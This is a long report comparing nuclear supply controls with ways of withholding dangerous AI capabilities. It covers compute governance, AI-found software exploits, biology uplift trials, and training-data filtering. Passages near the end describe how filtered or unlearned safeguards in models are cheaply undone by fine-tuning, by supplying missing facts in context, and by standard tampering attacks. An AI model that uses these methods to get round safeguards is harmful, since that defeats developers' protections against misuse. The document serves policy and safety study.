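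India commissioned its own reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1964 to extract the plutonium. The chemistry was no longer secret, because American scientists had described the main process at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Indian scientists and engineers had also trained in American and Canadian laboratories. The political scientist Nicholas Miller notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that India used its nuclear energy programme to justify the fuel-cycle plants that later gave it weapons material.

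Both suppliers saw the danger before the test. In 1970 the United States told India in a diplomatic note that it would not consider nuclear explosives made with CIRUS plutonium "peaceful", whatever their intended purpose. In 1972, according to Schneider's cable, Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board thought that enough material for a first device could easily go missing and pass for scrap or processing losses. American intelligence still did not predict the test. The Wilson Center's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* describes an official post-mortem that attributed this failure to the low priority policymakers gave to India and found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test.

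India called the device a peaceful nuclear explosive and denied that it had broken its word. The claim was less strange in 1974 than it sounds now, because India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Article V of the treaty provided for peaceful nuclear explosions. Schneider also reviewed Indian officials' public statements and found "no dissimulation", since Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had said a year earlier that India was studying peaceful uses of nuclear explosives. But Dawn reports that CIRUS later produced much of the plutonium in India's weapons stockpile.

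CIRUS passes two of the five tests of separability, because reprocessing was a distinct step and the reactor was useful for research and isotopes without it. It fails the scarcity test because reprocessing depended mainly on published chemistry and trained chemists, and India had both. It fails the detection test because India audited itself. The separation also did not last, since India had a reprocessing plant about four years after the reactor started. Better inspection would have helped most, but to settle the argument over the word "peaceful", the suppliers would have needed a contract that explicitly ruled out explosives.

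The supplier countries were slow to work out how to prevent a repeat. A month after India's test, Canada's foreign minister, Mitchell Sharp, asked US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger how to stop the technology spreading and what to tell Argentina and Egypt, which also wanted nuclear energy. According to the Wilson Center (1974) summary of their meeting, Kissinger admitted that American nuclear safeguards had been "lousy" too, and evidently had no answer for Sharp. Canada suspended its nuclear cooperation with India and ended it in 1976.

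The commentary *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* accuses the US government of covering up its part in CIRUS, and says that Congress's anger on learning of the heavy water led to the Nuclear Nonproliferation Act of 1978. The act required customer countries to accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves or bought elsewhere. According to Miller, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992, eighteen years after India's test. Either rule would have covered the Trombay reprocessing plant.

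### A theft from Urenco, and a plant South Korea did not get

Pakistan obtained centrifuge technology from Europe without any agreement to share it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in Europe, went to work in 1972 for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, the enrichment company set up by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. His employer had him translate centrifuge documents, and when he left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 he took designs and the names of component suppliers. He then led Pakistan's enrichment programme. The designs saved years of work, but Pakistan also had help from China. Kroenig (2009) records in *Importing the Bomb* that China transferred enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully working. From 1987 to 2002 Pakistan, with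 Khan's help, passed sensitive technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Suppliers could sometimes stop the dangerous step while the civilian programme went ahead, as happened in South Korea. The country started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, began building power reactors shortly afterwards, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors unless South Korea gave up the plant. South Korea was counting on nuclear electricity after the 1973 oil crisis. It dropped the French plant, and by the end of the decade it had given up the weapons programme. Miller acknowledges that American threats to withdraw military protection and aid also played a key role, so the case does not show that pressure through nuclear trade alone would have been enough. CNAS (2026), a report from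 a Washington think tank, still includes South Korea as one of its three case studies of potential proliferators.

### Three ways to count nuclear help

India and South Korea both received civilian nuclear help while they were interested in weapons, but only India built them. Political scientists have therefore looked for a pattern across all countries.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, assembled a dataset of more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. The risk extended to help that suppliers usually regard as harmless, such as training scientists or providing a research reactor. He concluded that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. He argued that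 civilian help lowers the cost of a weapons programme, so a government under threat is more tempted to begin one. In his 2012 book *Atomic Assistance*, he separated the agreements by type and found that those concerning nuclear energy were also associated with a higher likelihood of seeking weapons.

Kroenig studied a much narrower kind of help, counting only "sensitive" assistance, which means enrichment or reprocessing technology, weapons material or bomb designs. Of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, three (Israel, China and Pakistan) had received such assistance. In a statistical analysis that controlled for other explanations, he found that recipients were more likely to acquire weapons, as were countries above a certain level of industrial development.

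He uses case studies to explain why sensitive help is so valuable. A recipient can copy a proven design, learn from people who have already made the mistakes, and spend less, and it may finish before anyone can stop it. France began helping Israel in the late 1950s, when Israel had only an atomic-energy commission and a small research reactor. France built a large reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, provided a weapon design, and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. By 1967 Israel could assemble a weapon. Egypt asked the Soviet Union and then China for comparable help, but both refused, and Egypt never built a weapon.

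Kroenig was also one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal a year later, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). His own research implies that only a few kinds of transfer are dangerous, whereas Fuhrmann's implies that nearly all of them are. A supplier that believes Kroenig can keep training physicists and selling reactors with little worry about contributing to proliferation.

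Miller asked instead whether having a nuclear energy programme makes a country more likely to seek or obtain weapons. He counted a country as having a programme once it had a power reactor under construction, and he left out research reactors. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a programme and whether it began pursuing weapons the following year.

| Country's situation | Country-years | Annual chance of starting a weapons programme |
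|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |
| Neither | 5,418 | 0.20% |

Countries with nuclear energy programmes appear slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme when only operating reactors are counted, but more than twice as likely when reactors under construction are included. The percentages are based on very few cases. About one weapons programme started in a country with an operating reactor, and the count rises to about four with reactors under construction, so three countries are enough to reverse the result.

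Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which could help them build weapons anyway. Miller adjusted for this with logistic regression, which in simplified form is

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁E + other factors.

Here p is the chance that a country starts a weapons programme in a given year, and E is 1 if it has an energy programme and 0 if not. The odds ratio, e raised to the power b₁, is the factor by which an energy programme multiplies the odds of starting a weapons programme. When Miller adjusted only for the passage of time, b₁ was 1.0, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.7. Once he included income and industrial capacity, the ratio fell to 1.4. The ratio for industrial capacity itself was 7.24.

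Miller ran nine such models, using three definitions of an energy programme and three sets of controls. None produced an estimate statistically distinguishable from zero. Seven of the nine estimates were negative, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because all the models draw on the same few cases. He concedes that the tests have limited statistical power. The results are evidence against a large effect of energy programmes, but they cannot rule out a moderate one.

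The evidence on which countries succeeded in building a bomb is even more limited. Of the nine countries that had an energy programme while pursuing weapons, four (44%) succeeded: France, India, Pakistan and South Africa. Of the eight that pursued weapons without an energy programme, three (37.5%) succeeded: China, Israel and North Korea. North Korea briefly had power reactors under construction in the early 2000s, and counting it in the first group widens the gap to 50% against 28.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

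### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what each scholar counted. Only one of the three studies includes CIRUS, the case that worried suppliers most, in its evidence.

| Study | What counts as nuclear help | Does CIRUS count? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements, including training and research reactors | Yes | More weapons programmes, and more of them succeed |
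| Kroenig | Enrichment or reprocessing technology, weapons material, bomb designs | No; India is not among his recipients | Recipients more likely to acquire weapons |
| Miller | A power reactor in operation or under construction | No; it was a research reactor | No clear effect on starting or succeeding |

Miller's result therefore offers no reassurance about research reactors, and he does not claim that it does. He argues that attributing weapons to nuclear know-how in general would be nearly circular, since nobody can build a bomb without some. He also points out that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began building a reactor. Their signatures may reflect an interest in nuclear technology more than any help they received.

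A related difficulty is that suppliers choose their customers. In a companion article, *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann (2009) found little sign that norms and nonproliferation concerns explain who receives civilian help, and that strategic interests explain it much better. Dangerous neighbours may therefore lead a country's allies to offer it nuclear cooperation and also lead the country to want a bomb. Controlling for security threats reduces this problem, but only for threats that scholars can measure. Selection could also make Miller's figures too reassuring if suppliers had refused reactors to the riskiest countries. He looked for such cases and found that outsiders had tried to deny reactors to Libya and Iran, but succeeded only with Libya.

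If governments signed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements and only about fifteen countries started weapons programmes, as Miller's figures imply, the great majority of agreements led to no such programme. Even if Fuhrmann is right that help raises the risk, which he may be, the risk from any single agreement may still be very small.

Miller thinks both findings can be true. He argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder to build, and that the two effects roughly cancel. A reactor programme attracts spies and inspectors. Among 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 14.8% of cases where the country had an energy programme and 51.5% where it did not. Assessments of countries with energy programmes were not significantly more accurate, however,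 because analysts mostly overestimated instead, which at least kept them alert. The declassified assessments are not a random sample, and India's surprise nuclear test in 1974 shows that a visible energy programme helps reveal a weapons effort only if someone is monitoring it.

An energy programme also gives outsiders leverage, because they can threaten to cut off nuclear trade. Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of years when they had an energy programme, compared with 8.9% when they did not. Taiwanese officials discussing American demands in 1977 mostly thought they had to accept, because they expected nuclear plants to supply half of Taiwan's electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Sweden, like India, had reactors that used American heavy water under a peaceful-use agreement. Swedish officials concluded that military use would violate the spirit of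 the agreement, and they later chose reactors that depended on American enriched fuel. The same kind of promise did not stop India, which had much less to lose from a cut-off of nuclear trade and a much more threatening neighbour in China.

Miller's reassuring result therefore holds only if suppliers are willing to use their leverage. India and Pakistan both faced American sanctions in the late 1970s, and Washington waived them when it had other priorities. A Belfer Center study also argues that nuclear supply can be used to restrain weapons programmes, noting that after 1974 most major suppliers helped only countries that joined nonproliferation agreements. Miller advises Washington against insisting on the "gold standard" that the Emirates accepted, because customers could buy from Russia instead and the United States would lose its influence over them. In 2017, only four of the 60 reactors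 under construction worldwide were exports by American companies.

His outcome measure also leaves out countries that stop just short of a weapon. He cites data showing that 21 countries developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had energy programmes. He considers this tolerable because such a country cannot start a nuclear war, but a neighbour may still feel threatened if it thinks the country could build a bomb within months.

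### What actually leaked

Civilian trade rarely supplied weapons material. Canada and the United States sent India no separated plutonium, and China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium deliberately, outside civilian trade. Equipment contributed more to weapons programmes and stayed useful for longer. A supplier can stop delivering fuel to a power reactor, but CIRUS, the reactor Canada supplied to India, ran on uranium that India could mine itself, and Canada had no practical way to take the reactor back.

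Civilian energy programmes gave governments political cover for building sensitive plants. South Africa cited its energy programme when it built the enrichment plant that later produced uranium for its bombs, much as India and Pakistan did with their own fuel-cycle facilities. This is hard to prevent because the civilian explanation may be true when a government first gives it. India may well have wanted a reprocessing plant for power reactors and only later decided to use it for weapons.

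The risk from trained people is the hardest to judge because inspectors cannot inventory what an engineer knows, and know-how matters for AI for the same reason. A general education in nuclear science is not enough for a country to build a working enrichment plant. Kroenig recounts that between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges, chemical enrichment, ion exchange and lasers, all without success, before it settled on separating isotopes with electromagnets. Iraq had scientists and spent billions of dollars, but it lacked people who had run such plants. Pakistan had Khan, who had worked in the European centrifuge industry, and Chinese technicians who stayed until the machines worked. Fuhrmann's warning about training covers both a physics degree and a job in a centrifuge laboratory, but these cases suggest that offering the job is far more dangerous.

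## Whether AI has a step equivalent to enrichment

Suppliers could keep enrichment to themselves because a customer can run a reactor without enriching its own fuel. To copy that arrangement for AI, a supplier would have to find a step that dangerous uses require but ordinary uses don't. Many critics of the nuclear comparison think no such step exists.

### The case that there is none

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, gives three reasons, the first of which is that AI is more general. Companies can use AI in almost any product, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most geopolitically significant use of nuclear technology is the bomb. The commentary grants that a model might help someone towards a weapon of mass destruction, but argues that a larger supply of physics PhDs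 might too, and governments do not regulate PhDs as weapons.

Another reason is excludability, meaning how far a supplier can keep others from getting something. An export cartel works only if its members control an item that outsiders cannot get elsewhere. According to the commentary, plutonium and enriched uranium are such items, but no AI input is. Compute comes closest, but people smuggle chips, rival manufacturers will eventually catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

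The commentary also argues that AI's strategic value grows gradually with its performance, like that of aircraft carriers or combustion engines, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon changes how other states treat its owner. The one exception for AI might be superintelligence, if the first to build it gained a lasting advantage, but the commentary calls that concept unproven.

The point about generality is the hardest to answer. The point about excludability is partly wrong about what was scarce in the nuclear case. According to the commentary, nuclear technology depends on finite, concentrated raw materials, but uranium ore turned out to be fairly common. Suppliers could instead withhold enrichment plants, which few organisations know how to build. The same is true of advanced chip factories.

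AI could have a step equivalent to enrichment even if its capabilities increase gradually. Uranium enrichment is also measured on a continuous scale, and governments still drew a line at 20% and built rules around it, although experts dispute the number. Similarly, a gradually improving model can at some point enable a small group to do something the group could not do before.

### What chips can stand in for

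Advanced AI chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and very few firms can make them. The AI Frontiers commentary itself notes that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML, while Nvidia dominates design. Training a leading model also takes a data centre full of these chips, which is hard to hide.

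*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal for halting large training runs on these facts. Its authors are advocates, one of them a member of the campaign group PauseAI, but their reason for preferring compute to other measures is sound. Regulators can measure compute before a model exists, whereas tests of a finished model may miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The authors concede that any fixed limit will become outdated as algorithms improve.

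Hatz finds the nuclear analogy useful mainly for the concepts it supplies, the mistakes it warns against and the bolder policies it brings into discussion. Several works in the review also apply it to controlling physical inputs such as chips. In one of these, Mauricio Baker argues that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones, provided that the treaty focuses on hardware and governments develop the verification methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who make the fullest case for governing compute, also point out where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and a developer can release a trained model's weights, a risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

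Chips therefore do well on scarcity, one of the five tests of separability, and fairly well on detection. But they do badly on the tests that made enrichment convenient to withhold. The United Arab Emirates runs its reactors without an enrichment plant, but a country without advanced chips has to rent them abroad or give up much of what AI offers. A FLOP count measures the size of a training run, not whether the model learned to read X-rays or to break into networks. A chip is more like uranium ore than an enrichment plant, because both peaceful and dangerous uses require it.

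### Looking for the step after the chips

A developer that has the chips still needs data, algorithms and two phases of training before it can offer a model to anyone.

Some data may have little use except to cause harm. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted into three tiers. SecureBio thinks models should refuse prompts in the first tier, which covers a narrow group of the highest-risk topics, answer those in the second only for verified researchers, and answer those in the third for everyone. If the experts are right, a small part of biology is purely hazardous, and developers can try to filter it out of the training data. But the middle tier exists because much risky biology is also ordinary medical research, and a capable model may infer some of what was filtered out.

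Withholding algorithms is less promising. A more efficient training method improves a model's French as well as its chemistry, and, like other ideas, it spreads easily. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's secrecy and concluded that key AI ideas would leak even from laboratories as well guarded as Los Alamos.

Pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, is the easiest stage to notice from outside. It is also the hardest to separate by subject, because the model learns grammar, programming and virology in the same run.

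In post-training, the shorter phase that follows, developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and do specialised work. This phase comes closest to a separate step like enrichment, because developers can choose whether to add skills during it. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, by further training its general model, GPT-5.5. The new model was better than GPT-5.5 at beneficial biology and about equal outside biology. OpenAI rated the new model's biological and chemical capability High, the level below Critical in the company's risk framework.

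Avoiding training in dangerous skills also seems to work, up to a point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains over the previous Opus model in coding, long office tasks, mathematics and science. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, judges the model close to Anthropic's strongest on many practical tasks but weaker at cyberattack and dangerous biology, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. This is the best evidence that the useful and dangerous skills do not overlap completely. However, the comparison is with Anthropic's strongest model, so Opus 5 could still be good at hacking.

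By deployment, the model's skills are already set, so the developer has to control who uses it and for what. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes how difficult this was in one case from May 2026. A scientist was using Claude to prepare a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and wanted to make the virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can inform vaccines. Anthropic became more worried when it found signs that the work was for a military research body, which was evidence about the customer rather than the biology. The company admitted it could not always tell weapons research from medicine, and said it blocked the doubtful cases.

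### Fixing a flaw and exploiting it

The best evidence on how far useful and dangerous skills overlap comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider make the software misbehave. Defenders and attackers both have to find the vulnerability, defenders so they can repair it and attackers so they can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it.

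Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they used it in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible mistakes, ran the program to check them, and wrote a report with a demonstration. A second copy of the model then checked whether the finding was real and important.

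One search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. It turned up a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a machine over the network, along with several dozen other findings. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the bug. An attacker could have run the same search with the same prompt and not reported the result.

Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. According to Carlini and colleagues, the ability emerged from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which also made the model better at patching flaws. Outsiders cannot check this account, and a developer may prefer to describe hacking skill as a by-product. The case of Opus 5 also suggests that training choices have some influence. But the account is plausible, because finding a subtle bug takes much the same understanding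 of a program as repairing it.

For a while, AI was better at finding software vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that this was true of Claude Opus 4.6, which was much better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. When the company had Opus 4.6 attack known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. A later model, Mythos Preview, produced 181 when the experiment was repeated. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability one of the main reasons for Mythos Preview's limited release.

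Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches a similar view using published scores on about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in exploit development, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It is less sure about vulnerability discovery. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with similar funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

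Writing exploits is therefore the best candidate for an enrichment step in computer security. A supplier could in principle offer a model that finds and repairs flaws but cannot exploit them, but it would be a worse defensive tool. A working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real, and Epoch thinks this is partly why Mythos Preview raises relatively few false alarms. Some companies also used the model to find which minor flaws could combine into a serious one, so they knew what to fix first.

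The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has independently tested Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Mythos Preview captured it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI drew no conclusion about whether the model could break into a well-defended network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that, a month later, a newer version captured the network in six of ten attempts and also completed a second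 network that no earlier model had completed.

The need for human expertise did much to limit the spread of centrifuges, but it is a weaker barrier with AI. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.

### How much help with biology?

The useful and dangerous skills overlap in biology too. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates misuse at Google DeepMind, told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026) that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. But it is far less certain how much AI adds to the danger in biology than in computing. Testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it succeeds, but they cannot ask volunteers to make a bioweapon. Someone who follows a model's advice also still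 has to do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on that laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience could use a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together these tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

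Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because far fewer people succeeded than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At the rates they saw, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

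Other measures suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at cell culture, against 55.3% of the other group, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

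The trial is good evidence that models of mid-2025 did not give beginners the skills of a virologist. Hong and colleagues warn against reading it as a worst case. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would have to, but they were also novices with four hours of training in using AI. The models are also out of date. The AI group used Claude Opus 4, among others, and Anthropic has since said that this model could not meaningfully help even a skilled user with dangerous biology, whereas its newer models can handle far more complex work.

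Computer-based tests of AI in biology have more worrying results than laboratory tests. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In another test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

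Developers have become less sure that their models are safe in this respect, and they still have little laboratory evidence. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for helping with novel biological or chemical weapons. It called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and thought a version without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced attacker. Later that year the developer Reflection compared one of its models with a rival, Kimi K3, by giving novices five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the trial could not measure hands-on skill or whether the plans would work.

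Newer tests go further but still run only on computers. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the same model highly capable but found no distinct improvement in biology over earlier models. None of these tests replaces a new version of the Hong trial with current models.

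### General models and narrow ones

The overlap between useful and dangerous skills is a problem mainly for general models. A program that only reads mammograms cannot write an exploit, however good it becomes. The nuclear comparison works well for such a program, which a supplier can share much as the IAEA shares cobalt-60.

A narrow model can still be dangerous. Biologists use design tools that learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked and killed *E. coli*. Such phages might one day treat antibiotic-resistant infections, but the same newspaper notes that a model of this type could also design toxins.

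General models have improved largely through huge amounts of compute, but a relatively small model can do advanced biological design if it has detailed enough data, so limits on chips would barely restrict it. The data would be the input worth guarding, particularly measurements of what makes a virus more dangerous to people. A supplier could withhold those measurements and still share other biological data.

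## Removing or locking dangerous abilities inside a model

A developer might be able to separate useful abilities from dangerous ones inside a model, even though no stage of AI production cleanly divides them. The developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. It can also try to erase dangerous knowledge after training, or confine that knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can delete. Another option is to leave the ability in place and restrict who can use it, which is how the leading developers now handle their most capable models.

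### Leaving dangerous text out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some models they first removed biology text that might help someone make a weapon.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list drawn from about 24,000 documents on subjects close to bioweapons. This search cleared more than 91% of documents. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then review the rest and keep the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much compute as training.

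For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the review and discarded every document the word search had caught, about 8% of the total. Much of this was probably harmless. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filter caught 98% of the hazardous material, but that only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions on fairly harmless biology, a proxy for weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance when tested without seeing the options side by side. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. However, these models were weak by the standards of the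 time, and the researchers accept that discarding so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of it over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models whose safeguards had been added after training.

A filter can also work on single words. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, hid individual tokens from training and kept the rest of each document. Their models, which had at most 1.8 billion weights, were too small to do anything dangerous, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The largest filtered model was as poor at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the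 equivalent figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering became more effective as the models grew.

Medicine was only a stand-in, but it is also one of the main things poorer countries want from AI. A supplier's filter could evidently remove almost all of a model's medical knowledge, either deliberately or through careless labelling. *Position* (2026) warns that the same tools could suppress information for political ends. A recipient would struggle to find out what was missing. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that developers who said they filtered their data gave no precise account of what they had removed.

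### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* was heavy by the standards of earlier research but used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat that fine-tuning as enough to reverse the filter and estimate that the chip time cost under $100.

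O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argued that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning could easily run thousands, and that the real obstacle might be finding good data. The biology questions and documents they used had cost another team more than $200,000 to assemble, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. But they said that nobody knows how much effort a usable dataset would take.

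For the specialised biology models discussed in the previous section, the data to leave out can be easy to find. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Developers of real models already do something similar. The training data for Evo 2, one of the models behind the designed bacteriophages, exclude viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

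Filtering weakened the models mainly on viral proteins. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Most of the effect came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference for the family that includes influenza.

The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins, which came from a public database. Even for the largest model, $47 to $79 of chip time restored the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but it would have to be far higher to deter a government or a well-funded group. Filtering a model, like denaturing uranium, is a strong barrier only to recipients who lack the means to undo it.

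A user may be able to get around filtering without retraining the model, by giving it the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models each one with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. The model adds little if a person could easily find the passage online, but it adds more if they have many specialist papers and cannot understand them.

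This weakness could be useful to a provider that keeps the model on its own servers. The provider could offer everyone a model that knows little virology and let approved researchers connect it to a library of virology papers.

### Facts are easier to remove than skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for scientific facts because they are precise and appear in only a small share of documents. If a model's training data doesn't include how a particular virus mutates, the model usually won't produce the correct answer.

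Coding is different, because repairing software and attacking it take similar skills. Even if a developer deleted every document about hacking from the training data, a capable model might still work out an exploit from what it had learned from ordinary code. Deleting that code too would ruin the model for most customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives coding as its example of this conflict between safety and usefulness.

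Biology may become more like coding as models improve. Anthropic's newest models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a viral shell used in gene therapy. The company had not explicitly trained them for the task, and the results it tested them on were unpublished. It is much harder to remove the reasoning that leads to new results than to filter out published ones.

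Filtering is also less reliable for attitudes and habits, such as a tendency to produce abuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that it seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Some researchers argue that a model must know hazardous material to refuse it precisely. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) therefore keeps hazardous sentences in the training text and puts a special marker in front of them. But Rathi and Radford found that models trained on text filtered of medical knowledge learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did. O'Brien and colleagues plausibly explain the disagreement by suggesting that a model needs examples of bad behaviour to recognise it but does not need to know a dangerous fact to refuse to discuss the subject.

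### Unlearning, and knowledge a developer can delete

Filtering requires a developer to decide what is dangerous before an expensive training run. Unlearning would let the developer decide afterwards, by adjusting a finished model until it can no longer use certain knowledge. The results have been poor. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard attacks on open-weight models, found that safeguards added after pre-training largely failed. It also cites an observation that researchers often report that their safeguards resist thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside testers find that the best methods withstand only several hundred.

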